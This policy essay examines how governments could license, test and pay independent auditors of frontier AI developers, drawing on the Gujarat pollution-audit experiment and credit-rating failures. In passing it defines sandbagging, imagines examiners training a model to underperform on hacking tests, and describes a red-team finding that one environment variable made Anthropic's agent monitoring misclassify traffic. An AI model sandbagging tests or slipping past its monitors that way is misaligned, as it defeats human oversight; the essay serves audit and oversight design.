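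Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. An authority that opens applications in 2027 can therefore test auditors for the lower two levels with some confidence. Because nobody has yet done an AAL-4 audit, it has little basis for judging who could do one well.

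The levels describe audits, but they also show which skills an applicant needs. AAL-1 mostly requires people who can test models. AAL-2 adds people who can check a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) and detect *sandbagging* (a model deliberately doing badly on a test). AAL-3 also needs specialists in the internal workings of models and in tracing how a company uses its computers. The FRONTIER Act describes only one kind of IVO licence. A licence would be more informative if it stated the depth of audit and the field of risk, such as "AAL-2, cyberattack". Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for accreditation, with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity.

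### What the ISO standards test

Governments may want to use ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for certifiers of AI management systems, as their entry test for auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 supplements them for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI.

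The standard published by ISO/IEC (2025) has clauses on general and specific technical competence, on how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and on the use of outside experts, with an annex on how much time an audit should take. Accreditors also watch applicants at work, which is a better test than reading a plan. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, was conducting witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation for 42001 and twelve more were pursuing it. This shows that an accreditor can build up a pool of auditors fairly quickly when there is a settled standard to assess them against.

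However, the accreditor watches an audit of a management system. Suppose a developer has a model try 200 times to break into a practice network, and it fails every time. Staff log the attempts, a manager signs the result, and a committee reviews the method each quarter. A management-system auditor would find all of this in order, but a skilled evaluator would ask whether the model had suitable tools and enough time. The evaluator might find that with a better set-up the model breaks in once in every four attempts, a dangerous ability that no record of the company's procedures would have revealed.

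According to the IEC (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 covers certification of organisations that provide, develop or use AI. A certifier could therefore gain its experience at banks and hospitals that use somebody else's chatbot, and never examine a company that trains frontier models. Accreditation under 42006 is decent evidence that an auditor can handle the procedural half of a compliance audit, but almost no evidence that the auditor can find dangerous behaviour in a model.

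### Joining accountants with evaluators

Technical evaluators may also lack auditing skills. An evaluator who can get a model to break into a network may not notice that the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released, or may not know how many customer records to sample before concluding that the filter was on for everybody. Accounting firms do this sort of work every day. Few organisations have both sets of skills, so Brundage and colleagues expect joint teams, formed by subcontract or as a consortium, to be common for some years. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit.

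The Malackowskis expect the large accounting firms to hire the technical people they need, and think the hard part will be fitting those people's work into an audit method that meets professional standards. But in a field with a few hundred specialists, a firm that hires twenty of them has probably taken them from an evaluator, a government institute or a developer. This makes the firm more competent without increasing the number of auditors in the country.

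Subcontracting also raises the question of who can judge the work. The FRONTIER Act would keep the licensed IVO fully responsible for its subcontractors' work. That responsibility is of limited use if the lead auditor cannot tell a good biological test from a bad one and approves whatever the biologists submit. Brundage and colleagues also concede that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. The lead should probably match the job, with an accounting firm leading a compliance audit and an evaluation group leading an adequacy assessment. In either case, the authority should examine the team that will do the work and check that the lead can spot a serious mistake in a specialist's report.

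### A test with planted flaws

An authority could examine such a team by giving it a model and a set of company records in which examiners have planted 20 flaws. The records might show a safety test dated after the model's release, or the filter switched off for 3 percent of customers. The examiners might also train the model to deliberately underperform on hacking tests, or leave the filter unable to recognise requests in Welsh. Applicants would get a few weeks and the same access as in a real audit at the level they are applying for. They would pass if they found at least 16 flaws.

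If an auditor finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 16 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws out of 20. An auditor that finds 60 percent of flaws passes about 5 percent of the time, and one that finds 90 percent passes about 96 percent of the time. The table compares other versions of the test.

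| Planted flaws | Needed to pass | Chance that a 60% auditor passes | Chance that a 90% auditor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 93% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 74% |
| 20 | 14 | 25% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 96% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.4% | 68% |
| 40 | 32 | 0.6% | 98% |

With 10 flaws and the same 80 percent pass mark, the weak auditor passes about three times as often as on the 20-flaw test, because a shorter test leaves more to luck. Raising the pass mark to 9 out of 10 brings the weak auditor's pass rate back down, but the good auditor then fails a quarter of the time. A test with 40 flaws would separate the two almost perfectly, at perhaps twice the cost to the examiners. Even the 20-flaw test sorts mid-level auditors poorly. An auditor that finds 80 percent of flaws passes it 63 percent of the time.

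The authority should limit retakes. An auditor who finds 60 percent of flaws on average has a 23 percent chance of passing the 20-flaw test at least once in five attempts, with new flaws each time. The authority also has to penalise false alarms, or an applicant could pass by reporting everything as a flaw.

The pass rate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the 20 flaws come in five families of four, such as four ways of getting round a filter, and an auditor finds either all of a family or none of it. An auditor with a 60 percent chance on each family would then pass 34 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, because the test in effect has only five questions. Examiners should therefore plant flaws that take different skills to find. They should also report results by field, since an auditor could miss every biological flaw and still score 16.

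More fundamentally, planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Examiners can plant only flaws they have thought of, which excludes the unexpected ones that are most worrying. Planted flaws also tend to be single faults with clear answers, whereas CAISI had to combine two flaws that looked useless on their own with a separate trick to break into ChatGPT Agent. Exam applicants know there is something to find, while an auditor that has visited a friendly client several times may no longer expect to find anything. If training companies start to coach applicants, scores will rise without much improvement in real audits. Brundage and colleagues warn of this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which people optimise for a measure instead of what it was meant to track.

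Examiners can make the test more realistic by using real flaws that developers have fixed but not published. They can also have two applicants examine the same real system separately, which requires no planted flaws. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first applicant found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that it catches about 60 percent of the flaws and that the system has about 20 in all. This method overestimates the catch rate if both applicants trained in the same place and overlook the same things, so it works best with dissimilar teams.

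A practical test might not need new legislation. The FRONTIER Act lists the findings officials must make before granting a licence, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commerce Department could add an exam in its regulations. California's agency could include one in its criteria for IVOs. A government institute such as CAISI or Britain's AISI would be the obvious examiner, although writing exam questions would take specialists away from testing models.

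### How high to set the bar

Suppose 10 strong auditors, which find 90 percent of flaws, and 20 weak ones, which find 60 percent, take the 20-flaw test. With a pass mark of 14, all the strong auditors and about 5 weak ones pass. With a mark of 16, the authority rejects on average less than half a strong auditor and admits only 1 weak one. Raising the mark to 18 excludes that weak auditor but also rejects 3 of the 10 strong ones, which is not worth it in a field this small. A stricter mark would make more sense if there were hundreds of good applicants, or if a single bad audit could do enormous harm.

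Strict requirements can also protect auditors that are already recognised. The worst is probably a requirement to have audited frontier developers before. Only developers can give access to their unreleased models, so they would in effect decide who becomes eligible to audit them. A practical exam is fairer to newcomers, because a university group that has never had a contract with OpenAI can still find 18 flaws out of 20. Long applications are less fair, because they favour a large consulting firm with staff to write them over a team of eight evaluators.

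A competence test that is too easy also does harm, because superficial auditors can then earn the same credential as thorough ones, and customers and investors who cannot judge the work cannot tell them apart. A registered auditor that charges $500,000 for a thorough audit then has to cut its price or lose clients to one that charges $100,000 for a superficial audit. A weak credential can be worse than none, because people who see that an auditor is registered may stop asking what it did.

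Technology trade groups have used the shortage as an argument against moving quickly. In a letter that the California State Assembly analysis quotes, they called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and asked for certified professionals bound by clear standards. Their description of the field is fair, but the profession could take a long time to appear if a state creates no demand for it first. According to the same analysis, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to explore licensing for evaluators while also giving money and other resources to organisations that want to become evaluators.

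A sensible compromise is to license auditors narrowly at first and raise the standard as more people qualify. A team could get a licence for biological risk at AAL-1, work under a more experienced lead on deeper audits, and apply for AAL-2 after a year or two. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take limited technical roles on audits, and many would learn that way. They think training academic researchers is especially promising, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

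The authority also needs to know how many of its licensed auditors could work at the same time. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. Counting licences alone could overstate capacity. Five organisations might each name the same fifteen biologists as their subcontractor and pass the entry test on the strength of those biologists' work. The authority would then count five auditors for biological risk, but if five developers needed an assessment in the same month, four would have to wait.

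## Deciding who pays the auditor and who chooses it

An auditor skilled enough to find a serious flaw may still have reasons to play it down. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that companies choose and pay their own auditors in markets as different as finance, food safety and flowers. The FRONTIER Act would extend this arrangement, known as auditee pays, to AI. A large developer would hire its own compliance auditor, and a very large one would also choose its own licensed IVO.

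### How an auditor comes to depend on a developer

If a developer has to pay for an audit whatever the report concludes, the pressure on the auditor comes mostly from wanting the next contract, not from the fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" An accounting firm that loses one listed company can approach thousands of others, but an auditor of frontier models that offends two developers may have lost a quarter of its market.

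An auditor that also sells other services to the developer has even more to lose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. A consulting company that examines a developer's safeguards while hoping to sell it other services would be in a similar position.

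Even an auditor that the developer doesn't pay needs access to the models, and the developer can refuse that access next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful with developers because "we want them to let us back in." CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR, which does not charge developers for its assessments, described the same "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing.

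Developers also give auditors free credits for using their models. These credits presumably cost a developer less than their list price, but a small non-profit would struggle to replace them. The amounts can be large. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and spent $600,000 of donated credits in three weeks. METR did not notice at the time because it was used to heavy usage and did not usually pay for it.

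Individual auditors may also have their own interests. Some will hope to work for the developer later, and Koivula and Tlaie compare them to regulators who join the firms they used to oversee. Others used to work there and still hold shares, which they usually cannot sell for some time. If an evaluator owns $2 million of a developer's stock, publishing a bad report that lowers the share price by 10 percent would cost the evaluator $200,000.

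### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious flaw and can either report it fully or play it down. An auditor that cared only about money would play it down whenever

*q* × *V* > *d* × *F*

Here *q* is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, and *V* is the profit from future work for that client. *d* is the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report, and *F* is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, legal bills and lost clients. The left side is the expected loss of profit from a harsh report, and the right side is the expected penalty for a lenient one.

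Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. Say the auditor charges $1 million a year, keeps $200,000 as profit, and expects the client to stay five years, so *V* is $1 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a lenient report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $5 million, it costs the auditor only $250,000 on average. The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

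| Arrangement | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a lenient report | Report that pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | $500,000 | $250,000 | Lenient |
| The same, with re-checks that raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $500,000 | $1 million | Harsh |
| The same re-checks, and the auditor also makes $1 million a year from consulting for the developer | $3 million | $1 million | Lenient |
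| The state assigns the auditor, without re-checks | $0 | $250,000 | Harsh |

The figures are invented, but they show why the choice of auditor matters. A fairly small penalty is enough if the developer cannot replace a harsh auditor with a gentler one, but otherwise the penalty has to outweigh all the business at stake. Actual penalties can be small. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, reports that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. A fine of that size would outweigh $500,000 of lost business only if the chance of exposure were above two thirds.

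Evaluators can be biased without intending it, even though few care only about money and many joined the field because AI worries them. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. An evaluator who has spent months with a friendly safety team may sincerely come to read an ambiguous test result the way the team does.

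### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator.

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a certified auditor. On paper, the scheme was stricter than most of the AI proposals. Each four-person team had to hold relevant degrees and renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw certificates from auditors that filed inaccurate reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But the plants chose and paid their auditors,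 and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the required readings. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a payment reported about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300.

In 2009 the researchers randomly divided plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, into two groups. The final sample had 240 plants under the old rules and 233 under new ones, which differed in four ways:

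- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

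Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* notes that this is unusual, because researchers generally cannot observe whether auditors tell the truth. Nobody has comparable figures for AI audits.

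Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably looked more believable. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors under the old rules had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. The new rules raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed at least half of the gap.

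Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The improvement held up when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the two systems, so the reform did not work by bringing in better auditors. These certified firms already knew how to measure pollution accurately, and did so for some clients while misreporting it for others, so a tougher entry test would not have caught them.

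An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants under the new rules had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment introduced the four reforms together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right, but they mainly argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. And if the fee were too low, an assigned auditor could not afford to take the readings. A legislature that adopted only one of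 these reforms could not count on getting the Gujarat results.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old average, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more.

The lessons carry over better to compliance audits than to adequacy assessments. A second team can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same kind of instrument, or recount how many hacking requests a filter blocks. But two good assessors could honestly disagree about whether the filter is adequate, so a back-check would not easily distinguish a lenient assessor from one with a different view. The supply of auditors also differs. Forty-two audit firms worked on these plants in the first year, and more firms wanted to work under the new terms than the researchers could use.

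### What official recognition did to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors originally bought the ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have mostly paid for their own. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to officially recognise particular agencies, and regulators used their ratings in rules on what banks, brokers and funds could hold and how much capital they needed. Borrowers then needed a rating from a recognised agency even if investors doubted it, because the rating determined which regulated buyers could hold the debt and on what terms. Official recognition guaranteed demand for an agency's ratings, accurate or not, and made it harder for unrecognised agencies to compete.

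According to Scholl, an AI policy researcher, banks before the 2008 crash packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate the packages. If one agency refused to give a package a AAA rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agency that refused lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

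Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite fit this account. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex loan packages more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the inequality would predict.

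Borrowers continued to choose and pay their rating agencies after the post-crisis reforms. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings up front, which made it harder for a borrower to withhold payment over a bad grade. But the borrower could still choose a different agency next time. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

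Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to behave as the rating agencies did, applying the minimum standard the government allows and competing on speed and cost. He doubts customers would correct this. People who buy a building want a strict fire code because they could be inside when it burns. But a company buying an AI service would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and might see a lightly audited developer as one that focuses on useful features.

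Supporters of IVOs accept part of this. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour, and he considers government oversight the remedy. In this view, the threat of losing a licence would keep IVOs honest, and competition would push them to develop better tests. Scholl replies that the rating agencies also had government recognition.

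Freedman's remedy works only if the government can detect a bad audit before a disaster exposes it, which probably requires something like Gujarat's back-checks. An auditor that expects nobody to check its work has little reason to fear losing its licence. Scholl's analogy is a persuasive argument against letting developers choose among licensed auditors, but a weaker one against licensing itself, since a state can license auditors and also assign them.

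Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve auditors' methods. But auditors could still compete to find more flaws, rather than to please developers, if the more accurate ones were rewarded. In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for the assigned plants, but in the second year the more accurate ones earned more. An authority could assign work to ten licensed AI auditors by lottery, giving two tickets each to the five that do best on re-checks and one to each of the others. Each of the better auditors would get about 13 percent of the work on average, and each of the others about 7 percent.

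### METR's refusal of payment

An auditor can also turn down developers' money, as METR does. Donors including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute fund the group, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier post about fundraising, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the group was open to donations from employees of AI labs, except senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding.

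METR has still been able to raise money despite the refusal. CNBC reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that an auditor can refuse payment and still receive valuable support from the developer. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its free credits. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of a complete AAL-1 audit.

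The investigators needed the credits because they used AI for much of the reading, which covered about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they warned this could weaken the investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calling the AI analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI was the inquiry's funder, its subject and the supplier of its main tool. "Funder" is a little unfair, since donors paid METR's staff and OpenAI covered only the computing. But METR could have removed the objection about funding by buying the credits itself, for less than 1 percent of its recent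 fundraising. To rely less on OpenAI's tool, it would have had to run more of the analysis on another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed that.

METR's dependence on developers for access is harder to remove. OpenAI set the terms and scope of the investigation, although it twice invited the team back after the planned two days. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the need for good relationships shaped the project's design, including a "silent exit option" for participating companies.

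This candour is admirable, and few commercial auditors would match it. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher otherwise. Refusing fees removes money from *V*, the value of the developer's goodwill, but access may be worth more than any fee to an organisation that exists to study frontier models. A legal right to enter and publish would strengthen METR's independence more than another large donation would.

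### Five ways to pay for audits

Who pays and who chooses are separate questions, and each arrangement below can go wrong in its own way.

| Arrangement | Who usually chooses the auditor | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | Quick to set up, and the developer bears the cost | Auditors compete to please developers |
| Pooled levy | The fund or the developer | No single developer controls an auditor's income | Developers control the fund, or keep the right to choose |
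| State assignment | A public authority | A developer cannot replace a harsh auditor | Officials make poor matches or favour auditors they like |
| Philanthropy | The auditor and the developer, by agreement | The auditor needs no fees | Donors lose interest or reward the findings they prefer |
| Public funding | The government | The auditor has no client to please | Budget cuts, or a government that wants its AI companies to look safe |

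Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. According to CNBC, Anthropic publicly justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool the money, and cites the bond-rating business as an example of what to avoid.

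Pooling has an old precedent. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV, the name German inspection organisations still use. Because the association also insured the boilers, it could lose money if its inspectors missed a fault. A fund that only paid for AI audits would lack that incentive.

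Assessments would cost developers little compared with what they spend on AI. Suppose seven developers qualify as very large under the FRONTIER Act and each needs $5 million of assessment a year, or $35 million in total. To qualify, each must have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so together they spend at least $23 billion a year on average. A levy of 0.15 percent of that spending would pay for the assessments. The U.S. House of Representatives bill already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of their own registration with the Commerce Department. Congress could add the cost of assessments to those fees without creating a new kind of charge.

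The levy should be compulsory, because under a voluntary one each developer would gain from letting the others pay. Developers also should not control the fund. An auditor that offends one developer today can look for work from others, but if the developers ran the fund jointly, that auditor might have no other source of work.

A levy does little, though, if developers still choose their auditors. An auditor paid from a central fund still loses work when a developer picks someone else, so the left side of the inequality hardly changes. Having the state assign auditors addresses this directly. California's November report recommends only that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters.

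The same report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. A 10 percent surcharge would add $300,000 to a $3 million audit, which gives developers a reason to ask for a less thorough one. Taxing the developers' revenue or computing would raise the same money without making careful audits more expensive.

An AAL-3 audit takes several years, so assigning auditors by lottery every year would remove them just as they began to understand a company's systems. A single, non-renewable three-year term would be more sensible, but it would not be enough by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors still skewed their reports in the plants' favor because a reputation for leniency could attract business from other plants.

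Before each draw, the authority would also have to check which auditors have the right skills and no conflicts of interest. If only two licensed auditors can assess biological risk and one has just hired the developer's former head of safety, only one is eligible and no draw is possible. A draw therefore requires an adequate supply of auditors, and officials might have to choose by hand at first. They should publish their reasons, since an auditor that depends on an official's goodwill can become as cautious as one that depends on a developer's.

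Donations and taxes are better suited to funding research and spot checks than compulsory audits. If a law requires a report on each of seven companies every six months, auditors need funding that arrives on time, and a foundation can change its priorities at any time. Donors who fear AI may also prefer alarming findings, which would tempt an auditor to exaggerate flaws. In a country that treats its AI companies as national assets, public funding could tempt an auditor to hide them.

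The best design for compulsory adequacy assessments of the largest developers is probably a close copy of Gujarat's, in which a levy pays auditors a fixed fee, a lottery assigns them from a qualified pool, and back-checks cover some of their work. Developers could still choose and pay their own auditors for voluntary tests, which are mainly meant to help them find flaws, because a lenient auditor would mostly mislead the developer that hired it.

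### Ownership bans and cooling-off periods

Existing rules mostly let developers choose their auditors but ban particular conflicts of interest. California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to be independent but lets developers choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act is more specific about the yearly compliance audit. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and neither payment nor its amount could depend on the audit's results. The audit report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on it.

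These rules address crude forms of bribery but not the main problem, which is that a developer could pay this year's fee in full and then hire a more lenient auditor next year. The clause covers free credits only if the developer ties them to the results. The ban applies to financial interests between the two organisations, so it is unclear whether it covers an individual evaluator with unsold shares in the developer. It would not cover an investor who owned part of both organisations. Shared investors could become a practical concern as commercial evaluators raise money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of AI models, announced a $40 million funding round in August.

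For licensed IVOs, the bill leaves most of the detail to the Commerce Department. The department's rules would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and examine the independence of their own staff and leaders. To get a licence, an applicant would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", but the meaning of that is unclear for an organisation whose income comes almost entirely from a few AI developers. The department could make the requirement more concrete by limiting the share of an IVO's revenue that may come from one developer, but a limit of 20 percent would require at least five clients, and there may be only seven in the market. The Government Accountability Office would also assess IVOs' independence in its yearly report on them and recommend changes to Congress.

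The bill's provisions on audits and IVOs do not include a cooling-off period, a minimum wait before someone moves between an auditor and the company it audits. American accounting law does include one. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The rule is meant to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer.

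A cooling-off rule for AI auditing would have to cover moves in both directions between auditors and developers. A year's wait before an auditor's lead assessor could join the developer seems reasonable, since few people would be affected. A year's wait for staff moving from a developer to an auditor would be a bigger problem, because developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. The rule could apply only to audits of the person's former employer, so that someone who left OpenAI in June could examine Google's models in July. Evaluators who cannot yet sell their shares in a developer should not audit it until they no longer hold those shares.

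The bill may also provide a basis for back-checks, because the official in charge could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. As drafted, the official can have the developer obtain that assessment, so the developer could end up choosing who checks its auditor. The department's regulations could instead require a lottery to choose the checker, and could set in advance the share of assessments to be checked, such as one in five.

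## Setting the auditor's access and its right to report

Even an auditor assigned by the state and paid from a levy can examine only what the developer shows it. Most outside evaluators have tested models by sending them questions over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such testing tells outsiders little about how a developer uses and guards its models internally.

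Their best example comes from Anthropic, where one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that software reads as it runs, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors became much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send questions to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

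### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor of a frontier developer needs four kinds of access, and losing any of them narrows what it can honestly conclude.

| Access the auditor lacks | What it can still report | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | How the released model behaves | Whether it was safe to release, in time to matter |
| Internal use of models | How the product treats customers | Whether the company contains and monitors its own agents |
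| Unredacted records | What the edited records contain | Whether the edits hide a failed test |
| Staff | What the documents describe | Whether people follow them, and what nobody wrote down |

Too little time limits an audit much as too little access does. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If evaluators find no dangerous ability in that time, they can report only that a short search found none.

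An auditor's conclusions also depend on who picks the evidence. Suppose a developer's agents ran a million sessions last month, and the auditor reads 300 of them and finds no breach of the rules. If the auditor drew the 300 at random, it can say with about 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all sessions contained a breach. (At exactly 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean sessions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.) Nearly 10,000 sessions could still contain one. If the developer picked the 300, the auditor can vouch only for those sessions.

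When accountants cannot get the evidence they need, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and AI auditors should do the same. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could describe what the agents had done in the transcripts but could not rerun the model to test their explanations.

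### One assessment under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, sets a detailed timetable for reporting. Suppose it is law, and a licensed IVO begins assessing a very large developer in January 2030. The IVO asks for the logs of the company's internal agents, the source code of the monitoring system, and interviews with the engineers who run it. The developer must provide timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary.

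The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It could probably require the IVO to read the code on a company laptop in a locked room, but not refuse to show the code. If the developer refused a request, the IVO would have to describe any material limitation in its report. Violating the access rules could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, but federal or state lawyers would have to sue to collect it, and the case could easily last longer than the assessment.

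In this example, the IVO finds that the monitors miss every agent launched from one internal tool. It recommends a fix and submits its report on 1 March.

| Deadline | Step | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO submits its report | The Commerce Department and the developer, simultaneously |
| 15 March | The developer describes what it has done or will do about the recommendations | The IVO |
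| 22 March | The IVO signs an opinion on whether those actions are adequate | The developer |
| 31 March | The developer submits a follow-up report that includes the IVO's opinion | The Commerce Department |
| 31 March | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report | The public |
| 1 September | The IVO submits its next report, unless it has chosen to report sooner | The Commerce Department and the developer, simultaneously |

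When the developer and officials receive the report at the same time, the developer cannot bargain over the final text before officials see it. But this provision does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions.

The second opinion, due on 22 March, is less well designed. It goes only to the developer, which can wait until the end of the month to pass it on. The IVO also has just a week to judge the developer's response, which may contain only promises. A developer could promise on 15 March to rebuild its monitoring system, receive a favourable opinion, and have built nothing by August. The department can order an extra assessment to check that the work was done, and probably should whenever the fix is important.

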